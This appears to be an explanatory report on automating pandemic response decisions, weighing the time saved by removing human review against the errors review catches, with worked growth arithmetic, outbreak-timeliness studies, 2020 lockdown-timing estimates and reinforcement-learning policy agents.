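# Speed and error in automated pandemic response: what happens when human review is removed

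## Pandemic decisions, who makes them and how speed and error are measured

Pandemic response means slowing a new disease as it spreads across countries and treating the people who catch it. Officials and doctors must decide, often with little evidence, whether a cluster of cases is real, whom to warn, what to close, and who gets the first vaccines. Software can now do part of this work, and a government could let it put measures into effect without anyone approving them first. That would save time, but it would also remove the person who might have noticed that a measure was wrong.

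Suppose laboratory tests find a new influenza virus in a few pupils at two schools in a city, and someone has to decide whether to close the city's schools. In a human-only response, people analyse the evidence and decide without an automated recommendation. An epidemiologist at the health department calls the hospitals, checks how many pupils are off sick, and makes the decision by phone with the head of the school system and perhaps the mayor.

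In a hybrid response, an automated system recommends or prepares a measure, and a person approves, changes or rejects it. The system can be simple. *Evidence-based Tool for Triggering School Closures during Influenza Outbreaks, Japan* proposes alerting school administrators to consider closing when influenza keeps 5% of pupils at home on one day, more than 4% on two days, or more than 3% on three. The two-day version looked like the best early warning, although the data came from a single city's school district. An administrator may know things the rule does not include, such as that the term ends on Friday.

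In a fully autonomous response, the system chooses the measure and carries it out without a person's approval. If the same absentee rule is connected to the school system's messaging service, the closure notice goes out to every parent on the second morning that absences exceed 4%. The calculation is the same as in the hybrid response, but the system now has the authority to act on it.

Computer scientists often use "autonomy" differently. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank AI agents by how much the AI model controls what a program does. Their scale runs from models whose output has no effect on the program's next step to models that write and run new code, the only level they call "fully autonomous". They argue that risks to people grow as users hand over control. In a pandemic, though, a more sophisticated system doesn't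 necessarily have more authority. A crude rule that automatically closes schools based on absences can do more damage than an advanced agent that only drafts memos.

The human-only process was also messier in practice than in the sketch above. During the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic ("swine flu"), national bodies made recommendations and local people decided on closures. According to *School closures during the 2009 influenza pandemic*, the decision fell to heads or school boards in the UK and Thailand, and to local governments or local representatives of the state in China, France and South Africa. In the United States it was not always clear who had the legal authority, and *School closure as an influenza mitigation strategy* describes disagreements between school administrators and health officials. In a large emergency, the decision may move to a mayor or governor. Campbell and six colleagues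 (2026), in *Impact, use, and implications of artificial intelligence in public health decision making*, attribute this shift to economic and political considerations and to elected leaders wanting control over decisions for which voters will blame them. Software does not settle who has the power to close a school, and somebody must hold that power before anybody can delegate it to a machine.

### The main kinds of decision

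School closure is a slow, broad measure. Other pandemic decisions are faster or narrower, and some of them nobody can take back.

| Decision | How long it can wait | What an official can undo | Who feels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming a signal | Hours to a few days, while other measures wait on it | Nearly everything, since a laboratory can test again | A few patients and their contacts |
| Issuing an alert | Hours | The message, at some cost in trust | Clinicians and hospitals across a region or country |
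| Quarantining a person | Hours, because the person may already be infectious | The order, but not the days lost | One person and a household |
| Restricting movement or closing schools | Days | The order, but not the lost schooling or income | A city or a whole country |
| Allocating tests, beds or vaccines | Minutes for a bed, weeks for a vaccine plan | The plan, but not a dose already given | The people who receive them and the people who wait |

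The last column is based on people deciding case by case. Automation can turn a narrow decision into a broad one. If a health officer wrongly quarantines someone, the mistake affects one household, but a program that applies the same faulty rule to every traveller from one region can repeat it thousands of times in a morning.

Mistakes made in confirming a signal carry into every later step. *Variability in school closure decisions in response to 2009 H1N1* describes a loop in the case definitions used in 2009. A suspected case became "probable" if there were other cases in the child's school, so several suspected cases could sometimes make one another probable. A person might notice this, but a closure rule that counted probable cases would have the same flaw.

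The alert error that worries people most is failing to send one. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sends alerts through its Health Alert Network to tell clinicians which diseases to look for, and hospitals use them to stock medicines and arrange staff. KIOS's *A drop in CDC health alerts leaves doctors 'flying blind'* (2026) reports that CDC issued six in 2025, compared with dozens in some earlier years, and had sent none about measles since March 2025, despite a large outbreak in South Carolina. A spokesman for the health department said it was false that CDC had pulled back. The agency's critics blame mass firings and political control rather than slow analysis. If they are right, faster software would not have produced the missing alerts.

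### Delay, error and harm

Decision latency is the time from the arrival of usable evidence to a decision that can be carried out. For the school closure, it runs from when the laboratory results reach the health department until there is an order that the schools can follow. It excludes the days when the virus spread before anybody tested for it and the time parents need to find childcare.

A policy error is a measure that is unneeded, missing, badly timed, of the wrong strength or aimed at the wrong people, judged on the evidence available at the time. Closing schools unnecessarily is a false action, while failing to close them when the situation called for it is a missed action. Human review, a check by a person with the authority to stop or change a decision before it takes effect, can remove some errors and add others. Suppose a system gets 10 decisions in 100 wrong, and a reviewer corrects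 six of those but also overturns one that was right. Five decisions are then wrong, so the residual error, the share of decisions that are wrong after any review, is 5%. One reason reviewers miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny.

A harmful outcome is damage from the disease or from the measures against it, such as deaths, wrongful quarantine or lost income. Such harm does not by itself show that a decision was an error, as the school closures of spring 2009 illustrate. At the start of May, CDC was advising schools with cases to consider closing for up to two weeks. Education Week's *Students Get ‘Flu Days’ Even as CDC Reconsiders* (2009) reported that 330,000 children were at home, and quoted CDC's acting chief, Richard Besser, as saying that the virus was apparently already circulating outside the schools. CIDRAP's *CDC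 scales back school-closure advice* (2009) reported that CDC reversed its advice on 5 May because the disease had turned out milder than it first seemed. The new guidance, CDC's *K12 dismissal*, advised against closing for a single confirmed case, left decisions to local authorities and told closed schools that they could reopen.

So hundreds of thousands of children missed school for what proved to be roughly an ordinary flu. That was a bad outcome, but the decision was defensible on severity because nobody could yet rule out a much deadlier virus. The timing of the advice is more open to criticism. Modelling studies suggest that closure needs to happen before 1 to 2% of the population has caught the virus to be useful, and *Variability in school closure decisions in response to 2009 H1N1* notes that in 2009 local spread was often discovered only after clusters had appeared in schools. Closing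 schools in response to such a cluster was probably late if the aim was to protect the wider town.

A reviewer on 1 May could not have corrected the judgement of severity, because the better evidence did not exist yet. Waiting four days would have corrected it, but that is a benefit of delay, not review, and with a deadlier virus the same wait would have been a missed action. An official can also make a policy error and suffer nothing for it, by ignoring a credible warning about a virus that then dies out.

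### How fast infections grow

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect. Epidemiologists write Rt for its value at a given moment, with the immunity and the measures that exist then. Above 1 the epidemic grows and below 1 it shrinks. R contains no unit of time, so it does not by itself tell anyone how long they have. For that one also needs the generation time, the average gap between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. If the gap is always the same length, then

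doubling time = generation time × ln 2 / ln R

where the doubling time is the time in which the number of infections doubles while growth is exponential. With a gap of five days and an R of 2.5, infections double about every 3.8 days. With the same gap and an R of 1.2, doubling takes 19 days. These are illustrative figures and not measurements of any disease. A delay of d days multiplies infections by 2 to the power of d divided by the doubling time, so one day's wait means about 20% more infections in the fast epidemic and about 4% more in the slow one. The same day of human review is expensive in one and cheap in the other.

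The reporting lag is the time between an infection and its appearance in the data. People take days to feel ill and more days to see a doctor, and laboratory testing and paperwork add further delay. Other sources show infections earlier than official counts. *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases*, by Yang, Shan and colleagues, cites studies in which viral traces in wastewater led clinical reports by up to a week and a system that read symptom reports on Twitter led official data by about 7.6 days.

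The epidemic keeps growing during the lag. If infections double every four days and the data are eight days old, the true total is four times the reported one, even if testing catches every case. In that case, when a school board sees that 0.5% of the town is infected, the true figure is already 2%, the latest point at which closing schools is useful. This lag is not part of decision latency, so removing the human reviewer does not shorten it.

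Removing the reviewer saves the time spent on review, and the harm this causes depends on the errors the reviewer would have stopped. The break-even delay is the length of review at which the harm from waiting equals the harm from the errors that review prevents. Review is worthwhile when it takes less time than this.

### Two things called human oversight

"Human oversight" can mean that a person must approve a measure before it takes effect, or that a person watches a system act and can stop it. Approval adds the reviewer's time to decision latency, but a wrong measure that the reviewer catches never affects anyone. With monitoring, the measure takes effect at once, and any error lasts until someone notices it.

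How much it matters whether a person approves a measure before it takes effect depends on the decision. If an automatic system closes the schools and the official watching it reopens them the next morning, the city has lost one day of school. If a system allocates a scarce dose of vaccine to the wrong patient, it is too late to stop the mistake by the time the monitor objects. Mitchell and colleagues prefer "semi-autonomous" systems, which keep some level of human control, but that term is loose enough to cover both systems that need approval before acting and systems that act first while an official watches. The second kind is still fully autonomous in the sense that matters for pandemic response, because nobody approves the measure before it takes effect.

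### What is in use in late 2026

Nearly all the tools on record are advisory. Campbell's team distinguishes analytical tools, which produce a map or a forecast for people to interpret, from decision support systems, which recommend a specific action. With both, people take the action. Systems that acted on their own did exist between 2020 and 2022, but the published reviews contain little about them.

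Harrison and Evans (2026) found only eight reports of AI that public health professionals had actually used in settings relevant to high-income countries. Their scoping review, which surveyed what evidence exists rather than how well the tools work, was published in October 2026 and screened 5,400 records and 155 full texts. Three of the reports concerned chatbots, two symptom checking, two the synthesis of evidence, and one a forecast of demand for health services. Most did not evaluate effectiveness robustly, and the available results were mixed. Users found one chatbot helpful, but another was ineffective and risked undermining trust in the organisation behind it. The review excluded outbreaks, so it cannot describe pandemic response directly, and its search stopped in July 2025, so it misses later work in a fast-changing field. It suggests that health agencies have little documented experience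 of routine AI use to build on in an emergency.

Campbell's review covers emergencies and also found little evidence. Of 13,239 records from 2014 to 2024, seven studies qualified, all about COVID-19. The systems studied include a Chilean dashboard that combined mobile-phone movements with health data, and Canadian software that sorted vaccine research for the country's immunisation advisers. In three of the seven studies, the AI mainly supplied information, and there was little record of what officials did with it. The reviewers caution that governments may be using such systems without publishing anything about them, which is plausible but hard to check.

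In *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Infectious Diseases*, Kim, Austin and colleagues selected 10 of 600 studies and tried to include only real-world use. In one, a system in Lombardy turned emergency medical records into daily COVID-19 warnings for each municipality and detected about 80% of active transmission. However, they interpreted real-world use loosely, including a model for allocating scarce antibody treatments in the United States even though its developers built it on the records of past patients.

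Public health agencies mostly use AI to save staff time on reading and writing, not to make decisions such as closing schools. Almost 10% of CDC's roughly 100 AI uses in 2025 were "agentic", meaning that the software carries out a multi-step task on its own, according to FedScoop's *CDC releases AI strategy, guidance with eye toward ‘agentic’ uses*. CDC's example is a research tool that speeds up reviews of literature and policy, and the agency advised state and local partners against using such tools for tasks that need professional judgement. ExecutiveGov's *CDC Releases AI Strategy for Public Health* (2026) reported that CDC also wants subject experts to review the output. In a survey of 105 field epidemiologists in Canada, Europe and the United States, 66% used AI, and 91% of those users had it troubleshoot errors in their code, according to CIDRAP's *Adoption of artificial intelligence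 outpaces training in field epidemiology programs*.

US health officials described the same division of labour at a panel on 12 November 2026, covered by the government technology news site MeriTalk. Henry Walke, who directs CDC's Office of Readiness and Response, said that a signal is sometimes just a clinician's phone call about a traveller with Ebola symptoms, followed by a consultation and a quick test. Deena Disraelly of the Department of Health and Human Services said that the decision to wake state and local officials in the middle of the night still rests primarily on human judgement. Both remarks are officials' descriptions of their own practice rather than measurements of it, and neither shows that human judgement is better. Still, people largely make even the decision to wake someone, which does little harm and is easy to reverse compared with other emergency decisions.

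In March 2026 Yang and colleagues proposed going further, with a framework in which AI agents for surveillance, risk evaluation, early warning and decision support pass work to one another. They illustrate it with an invented outbreak. The surveillance agent links social media posts about severe coughs and dying poultry to an unidentified virus in the same district's wastewater. The risk agent runs a simulation, finds that Rt could exceed 2.5 within seven days and classifies the event as high risk. The warning agent drafts one alert for the local disease control centre and another for community health workers, and both drafts are held until a person verifies them. The last agent ranks three measures for officials to consider: closing live poultry markets in the district, moving antivirals from a neighbouring province, and screening for fever at transport hubs.

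The scheme is still a hybrid response despite its automation, and Yang and colleagues treat human approval as a legal and safety requirement before anyone acts on a recommendation. They claim that the scheme saves hours of drafting in the warning step. They concede that governments often lose the early days of an outbreak to bureaucracy and political reluctance, and that better analysis can only partly solve this problem. They recommend running the agents silently alongside existing systems first, then deploying them under close supervision, "with gradual autonomy as confidence in model performance grows", but they do not say how good the performance would have to be.

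## How long a response takes and what a day of delay costs

Weeks can pass between the first infection in an outbreak and the first measure that slows it, and human review takes up only some of that time. How much a health department gains by removing the review depends on how long the other steps take.

### From the first infection to a measure in force

Suppose again that a new influenza virus reaches a city and the city eventually closes its schools. A girl catches the virus and falls ill a few days later. Her parents wait to see if it passes, then take her to a doctor, who has to suspect something unusual before ordering the right test. The laboratory sends the result to the health department, where staff work out how far the virus may have spread. Someone recommends closing the schools, someone with authority agrees, and a lawyer drafts the order. Then the schools have to tell parents,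 and parents have to keep their children at home and away from other children.

| Stage | What takes the time | How much of it automation can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Infection to symptoms | Incubation | None, though wastewater tests can find a virus before patients come forward |
| Symptoms to test | Patients put off seeing a doctor, and doctors don't suspect the disease | Little, beyond reminding doctors what to look for |
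| Testing | Collecting samples, moving them, laboratory work | Little |
| Reporting | Typing in data and getting it to the right office | Most |
| Analysis | Reading reports, running models | Most |
| Recommendation | Finding the guidelines, writing a plan | Most |
| Approval | Reaching the right person, discussion, meetings | All, if nobody has to approve |
| Legal order | Drafting, signature, publication | The drafting, or more if the law lets a system issue orders |
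| Delivery | Finding staff, tests, vaccines and money | Little |
| Public compliance | People have to hear the order, understand it and be able to follow it | Little, beyond faster messages |

Decision latency covers the four stages from analysis to the legal order. A hybrid response can be as fast as a fully autonomous one in the first two stages, because software does that work in both kinds of response. Comparing a fully autonomous system with people working unaided therefore overstates the time saved by removing the reviewer, since the software would have saved some of that time even with a reviewer.

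### Measured durations and the 7-1-7 target

The most systematic measurements come from health ministries that time their own outbreaks against the 7-1-7 target. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* dates the target to July 2021. It allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the public health authorities and seven days to complete the early response. For a disease that is new to an area, the clock starts when the first known patient develops symptoms, so the incubation period doesn't count. An outbreak counts as detected on the date anyone first records it in any system. The early response is complete when officials have taken every applicable action on a list of seven, which includes sending out investigators, getting laboratory confirmation, starting measures in the community and informing the public.

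Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, went back over 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. The median event took 6 days to detect and 8 days to respond to, while notification usually happened on the day of detection. Only 11 of the 41 met all three targets. The medians hide large differences between diseases:

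- The six respiratory outbreaks, all COVID-19 or influenza, took a median of 4 days to detect and 4 to respond to.
- Diseases that insects and similar carriers spread, such as dengue, took 38 days to detect but also only 4 to respond to.
- Outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles took 16 days to detect and 31 to respond to.

Each country picked its own events, partly for the quality of the records, so these figures may not describe its typical outbreak.

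Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, assessed 1,435 events in Thailand that met the national criteria for a health threat between January 2024 and June 2025. The median times were 0 days to detect, 0 to notify and 2 to respond, and half of the events met all three targets. Thai law requires officials to report the most dangerous diseases, such as Ebola and plague, within 3 hours and to investigate within 12. For these diseases, notification was on time in 95% of events and response in 99%, but detection in only 71%. The legal deadlines may well have sped up notification and response, but they can't speed up detection when a patient hasn't yet gone to a doctor.

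Neither study timed approval separately, and both counted in whole days, so a review of a few hours would not show up. In the five countries, officials began at least one response action within a day of notification in 33 of the 41 events. In those 33 events, removing review could have brought the first action forward by a day at most, although it is much easier to get permission to send out an investigator than to close a city's schools.

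The five countries' officials also listed 129 bottlenecks. The most common bottleneck in detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease (12 of 41). In notification, it was a failure to report (7 of 32), followed by technical trouble such as poor network coverage (4). The response most often had to wait for money and other resources (9 of 56), laboratory confirmation (7), or protective equipment, treatments and other countermeasures (7). Slow approval is not one of the common categories, though some of it may be counted under poor coordination between agencies (6 of the 129). The officials who drew up the list were also responsible for the response, and may have been reluctant to name their own superiors as a bottleneck.

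### Where software saves time

Automation looks most useful where people spend their time reading, typing and passing on information. Exploratory research reported in the Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) found that AI can gather scattered outbreak information faster than people can by hand. The centre, the European Commission's science service, wants human oversight in place before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance.

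*The Digital Health Perspectives*, a July 2026 technical report from the Joint Research Centre, describes prototypes that use language models to turn outbreak reports, including the World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News, into structured data that analysts can search. Combining several models gave more reliable results than using one. The models still tend to produce false information, and they are slow to incorporate new knowledge, which is a problem when the disease is new.

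Reading outbreak reports faster speeds up the response only if reading them was causing the delay. On 30 December 2019, ProMED, a network whose staff sort outbreak reports by hand, flagged posts on the Chinese site Weibo about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan (McKee, Rosenbacke and Stuckler, 2024, *The power of artificial intelligence for managing pandemics*). The UK government introduced its first advisory restrictions 77 days later. A program might have found the same posts a few hours or even days sooner, but there is no reason to think Britain would then have acted sooner.

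Some reporting delays have even simpler causes. Watakulsin and colleagues mention an outbreak of diarrhoea in a camp in Thailand that officials detected late because aid workers contacted local health staff through the wrong channels. The authorities responded with a data-sharing protocol, which did not require AI.

Writing the plan is the stage with the clearest measured saving. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiPlanAgent*, built a system in Shanghai that turns a short outbreak report into a list of tasks. It works in four steps:

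1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, identifies the disease in the report.
2. The software fetches every official response measure for that disease from a database of national and Shanghai guidelines.
3. The model checks which trigger conditions the report meets, such as whether there is a confirmed case.
4. The model writes the task list and gives each task a responsible office and a deadline.

Mao and colleagues tested the system with 25 public health and emergency professionals, who averaged 8.5 years of planning experience, and 16 scenarios, two for each of eight diseases. People working by hand took an average of 24.5 minutes to write a task list, and their lists contained 68.7% of the actions that national guidelines call for. With the system, the time fell to 1.5 minutes and the share of those actions on the list rose to 82.4%.

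The improvement in quality is probably smaller than those two percentages suggest. The system scored 82.4% on a second draft, written after it received simulated expert feedback. Its first draft scored 78.0%, which is a fairer comparison with people who wrote their lists without such feedback. The graders used a checklist from national guidelines, and the system had guidelines of the same kind in its database. Plans also lost marks for missing actions but not for unneeded ones, so a plan with many unneeded actions could in principle get full marks. The second draft still left out about one essential action in six.

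The time saving is better supported, though not exact. The first draft took 1.8 minutes and the second 1.5, and since the second builds on the first, a user who wants both presumably needs about 3.3 minutes. That is still far less than the 24.5 minutes needed to plan by hand, but it leaves hardly any time for a person to check what the system has written. Mao and colleagues mostly give the saving as 93.9%, which matches the 1.5 minutes, but their conclusion gives an inconsistent figure of 61.8%. They also say they randomly assigned participants to plan by hand or with the system, yet they report results with the system for all 25, so it is unclear which participants used which method.

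A larger limitation for pandemic response is that the database covers only eight known diseases. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the system has difficulty adapting to a new pathogen that has no guidelines. People planning by hand would also have trouble, but they could reason from similar diseases. The trial does not show how well the system would do this.

### The growth factor

A delay multiplies infections by the growth factor introduced earlier, 2^(delay / doubling time). The table shows the resulting percentage increase in infections by the time the measure takes effect, for delays from an hour to a week. The percentages are illustrative.

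| Delay | Infections double every 3 days | Every 7 days | Every 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 6 hours | 6% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 1 day | 26% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 days | 100% | 35% | 16% |
| 7 days | 404% (five times as many) | 100% | 41% |

If closing schools makes the epidemic shrink at the same rate whenever it happens, a city with 26% more infections when it closes them will have about 26% more throughout the rest of the wave. If closing them does not slow the virus, waiting causes no additional infections.

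With a three-day doubling time, waiting a day increases infections by about 26% at any size of epidemic, which means 26 more infections when there are 100 and 26,000 more when there are 100,000. Even the early delay matters if the measure will be needed eventually, because the 26 extra infections grow along with all the others. The formula no longer holds later, when many people are immune or have started to avoid each other.

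For the Shanghai trial, the formula gives a reduction of only about 0.4% in infections from saving 23 minutes on a plan, even when infections double every three days. The plan then has to be carried out, and the time limit for investigating a dengue case in the system's own database is 24 hours. The saving matters more if one office has to write plans for a hundred clusters at once. Saving 23 minutes on each adds up to 38 hours of work, and the clusters at the end of the queue would otherwise wait for days.

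Approval can take much longer than 23 minutes, so the gain from removing it can be larger. If approval takes six hours, the fully autonomous response has 6% fewer infections to deal with in the fastest of these epidemics and about 1% fewer in the slowest. These figures don't include the harm from any errors the reviewer would have caught.

### How later stages use up the time saved

Some measures can start only at certain times, so a review delays them only if it misses a deadline. The delay can then be far longer than the time the reviewer spent. Suppose a system recommends at 10 a.m. that the schools close. If an official approves the closure at 2 p.m., the schools will close the next morning, as they would have without the review. But if the official approves it at 11 p.m., when most parents are asleep, the closure may slip by a whole day.

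Data that arrive in batches have a similar effect. In *A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations*, Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) trained a program to choose lockdowns and travel restrictions every seven days in a simplified model of COVID-19. If evidence is equally likely to arrive at any point in the week, the program takes 3.5 days on average to act on it, and infections with a three-day doubling time more than double in that period. Nobody has to approve the program's choices, but an official who checks the figures every morning and takes a day to decide would usually be faster.

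Supplies matter most for measures that need a lot of them. If a vaccination campaign has to wait two weeks for doses, approving it a day earlier won't start it any sooner, unless the approval releases the order for the doses. Bochner and colleagues found that quick mobilisation of resources by national governments was one factor that sped up responses.

Legal orders can also delay a response. Software can draft an order in seconds, but the draft binds nobody until a person or body with legal authority issues it. Governments can shorten this wait by authorising measures in advance. If officials give advice instead to avoid the wait, people may not know what they have to do. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, confusion between advice and law in the UK undermined trust and compliance, and in some cases made it practically impossible for the police to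 enforce the rules.

The same inquiry, an independent public investigation of the UK's response, gives an example of how long approval can take when politicians disagree or hesitate. The Welsh Government received advice on 5 October 2020 that it needed further restrictions, and it started a two-week "firebreak" lockdown 18 days later, on 23 October. Even if infections had been doubling only every 14 days, they would have multiplied by 2.4 in that time. The 18 days presumably included some preparation as well as argument about whether to act.

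Faster tools for analysis or drafting would have left most of the Welsh delay in place. A fully autonomous system could have removed it, but only if ministers had already given the system the power to lock down Wales. That seems very unlikely, because the cabinet needed 18 days to decide on one lockdown and would have been authorizing software to impose any number of them.

After a measure comes into force, it takes more time to tell whether it is working. *Dynamics of COVID-19 under social distancing measures* describes a simulation in which restrictions begin when about 1% of people have caught the virus. If the restrictions stop all transmission, the number of people with mild infections peaks about 2 days later, severe infections after 9 days and critical infections after 15. With restrictions that are 70% effective, which the modellers consider more realistic, the peaks come after about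 7, 17 and 30 days. An automated system that tracks intensive care beds could revise its policy every hour, but the bed counts would not provide good evidence about its latest decision for a month, and in the meantime it might keep adding unnecessary measures.

### Estimates of what earlier action would have saved in 2020

Researchers use models to estimate what would have happened if lockdowns in 2020 had started earlier. They fit a model to the recorded cases or deaths, change the date on which the measures start, and recalculate the outcome. *Better strategies for containing COVID-19 pandemic* applies this method to the United States, where the reproduction number began a sustained fall after the government declared a national emergency on 13 March. The modellers shifted the same fall to start on 8 March or 18 March and recalculated the deaths.

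The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* relied on an estimate of this kind. It found that by 13 March 2020 it was clear that there were several times as many cases as the government had thought. The government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The report concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, which it said would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000.

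The figure of 23,000 matches the model in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, in which a lockdown one week earlier reduces deaths in England's first wave from 48,600 to 25,600, with a wide 95% range of 15,900 to 38,400. A lockdown one week later raises deaths to 132,800, with a range of 91,900 to 180,700. The modellers also warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, although the government could have avoided that by also bringing forward its autumn measures. An earlier lockdown might therefore have only delayed some of the 23,000 deaths.

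A week is much longer than most reviews take. If the benefit in that model built up at a constant percentage rate over the week, locking down one day earlier would have prevented roughly 4,000 deaths, and six hours earlier about 1,100. These figures are an illustration, not a result of the model, and they assume that the police, employers and everyone else could have been ready six hours sooner. But they show why even a short review can lead to many more deaths when a large epidemic is growing fast.

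Earlier action can also reduce the harm from the measures themselves, because restrictions may not have to last as long. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* simulates England with both voluntary distancing and the lockdown starting a week earlier. Confirmed cases up to 1 June fall by 74%, and total deaths fall by 34,000. Infections reach the level actually seen on 1 June after 35 days of full lockdown instead of 69.

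Results for other countries are similar. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review of epidemic models, describes a model of China's epidemic that estimated 40,991 cases by the end of April if measures had started five days earlier and 351,874 if they had started five days later. For Germany, Dehning and colleagues found that moving the start of social distancing by five days changed the number of cases at least threefold.

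The growth formula reproduces most of these estimates. A factor of 8.6 over ten days in China and a factor of three over five days in Germany both correspond to a doubling time of a little over three days, and the 74% reduction in England corresponds to about 3.6 days. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each model takes the rapid growth of early 2020 from the data and runs it for more or fewer days, which is bound to produce a large effect. The models cannot show whether people would have behaved the same way if the order had come on a different date.

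A government's general readiness to react may matter as much as the date of one decision. Abdollahi and colleagues cite research by Rahmandad's team in which making policy slightly more responsive reduced deaths by 14%, more than vaccinating half the population would have. Responsiveness presumably includes the strength of a response as well as its speed, so the 14% is not an estimate of how many deaths faster approvals would prevent.

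### People who acted before the order

One objection to all these estimates, raised by McKee and colleagues, is that many people had already acted while politicians were debating when to restrict movement. If these people had begun to work from home and avoid crowds, infections were already growing more slowly, and the date of the order mattered less than the models imply.

Suppose infections double every three days at first, but people become cautious and the doubling time rises to seven days before the government acts. Under the growth formula, a week's delay then doubles infections instead of multiplying them by five. Similarly, deaths in the England model are 1.9 times as high with the actual lockdown date as with a lockdown one week earlier. Accounting for people's earlier caution can therefore remove much of the estimated benefit of acting sooner, but the remaining benefit can still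 be large.

The simulations in which England's lockdown is half as long move voluntary distancing forward together with the legal order, so they estimate what would have happened if the whole country had reacted a week sooner. Signing the order a week sooner would have changed only part of that reaction.

However, people learn much of what they know about a new disease from officials, so an earlier warning can also lead them to change their behaviour sooner. The UK inquiry concluded that if the advisory restrictions had been introduced before 16 March, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* mentions social distancing and the isolation of people with symptoms, together with their households, as the steps that might have avoided a lockdown. If that is right, speed is valuable partly because it warns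 people sooner, and a mistaken warning does less damage than a mistaken lockdown.

Voluntary caution did not look sufficient in March 2020. The inquiry rejected the criticism that the lockdown was a mistake and found that without it, the growth in transmission would have led to an unacceptable loss of life. Some people also cannot choose to keep away from others. An office cleaner who knows the danger may still have to go to work until the government closes the office.

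The objection is weakest for quarantine and contact tracing. Someone who has caught the virus but feels well has no particular reason to stay at home until a health officer calls, and the later the call comes, the more people she may infect.

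## How automated policymakers choose measures and where they go wrong

A fast automated policymaker is useful only if it usually chooses the right measure. Researchers have built two main kinds for epidemics. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, from simulated or past epidemics, which measure scores best in each situation. A language-model agent reads a description of the situation and proposes a measure. The evidence on both comes from simulations and historical records, because it would be unethical to train these systems by trial and error on a real population.

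### Learning from a score

Most of the simulators divide a population into groups and use equations to move people from one group to the next each day. In the common SEIR model the groups are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and recovered. A lockdown lowers the rate at which infectious people infect susceptible ones.

To train a reinforcement-learning agent, a programmer connects it to such a simulator or to records of a past epidemic, without giving it a rule about when to lock down. The agent receives a few numbers that describe the epidemic and picks a measure, at first at random. The simulator moves forward by, say, a week and returns new numbers and a score, which the agent uses to update its estimate of that measure's value in that situation. Over thousands of rounds, the agent picks at random less often and more often chooses the measure with the highest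 estimate.

The program that Abdollahi and colleagues built to set restrictions once a week is of this kind. It learned from the COVID-19 records of 186 countries. Its input is seven numbers: cases, recoveries and deaths, the growth rate of each, and the size of the population. It has nine options, because it combines three levels of lockdown (none, limits on gatherings, national lockdown) with three levels of travel restriction (none, suspended flights, closed borders). The algorithm, a "dueling double deep Q-network", estimates the long-run score Q of measure a in situation s as

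Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (average of A over all nine measures)

V(s) is how good the situation is whatever the government does, and A(s, a) is how much measure a adds. Separating the two helps because the choice of measure matters a great deal in some weeks and hardly at all in others.

The weekly score rewards fewer infections, fewer deaths and more recoveries, with weights of 2:1:1, and does not penalize restrictions. After 100 simulated weeks, the agent's cumulative score was about 12.5% of the population, against 9.5% for the policies that governments had followed. The agent never ordered a national lockdown. It suspended flights in 98% of its decisions, and in 57% it also limited gatherings. Governments restricted neither flights nor gatherings in 57% of their decisions.

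The agent suspended flights almost permanently. Abdollahi and colleagues describe its choices as balanced and moderate, but suspending flights for that long is moderate only in a model where flights have no value. The score also leaves out the economy, so protecting it can't be why the agent avoided lockdowns. The reason may be that governments ordered lockdowns when their epidemics were at their worst. Lockdowns and bad weeks would then appear together in the records, and an agent trained on them may treat the lockdown as the cause.

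The comparison also favours the agent, as Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge. The agent had learned from the history of the whole pandemic, while governments were facing a new disease. Governments also used many measures that the model leaves out, and had to worry about money, politics and public acceptance.

No one knows how the agent would handle a disease unlike COVID-19. Abdollahi and colleagues tested it on a fifth of the records, which they had kept out of training, but those records came from the same pandemic. They then trained an agent in a simulator, where it did better at the end of training than at the start. This shows that the agent can learn, but it doesn't show that what it learned would apply elsewhere, and they warn that it may learn quirks of the simulator. If the disease were unfamiliar, the agent would still choose one of its nine options, because it cannot decline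 to choose. It also receives no information about age, so it could not distinguish a virus that kills mainly children from one that kills mainly old people.

### Several goals at once

To combine health and economic goals into a single score, somebody must decide in advance how many infections a month of closed shops is worth. Chen and Zilka (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, try to avoid this by using multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives separate scores for new infections, new deaths and economic cost. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one goal without doing worse on another. There are usually many such policies, and officials pick among them by stating their priorities. The agent, a "Pareto-Conditioned Network", takes those priorities as an input, so it doesn't need retraining when they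 change.

The automated policymaker that Chen and Zilka tested set closures, vaccination and quarantine, each on a scale from 0 to 10, during a simulated 50-day epidemic in a scaled-down United Kingdom. When asked to balance health and the economy, it kept all three levels below 3. When told to prioritize reducing infections, it imposed strict measures early and eased them as cases fell. When told to prioritize the economy, it imposed no measures, and infections rose unchecked.

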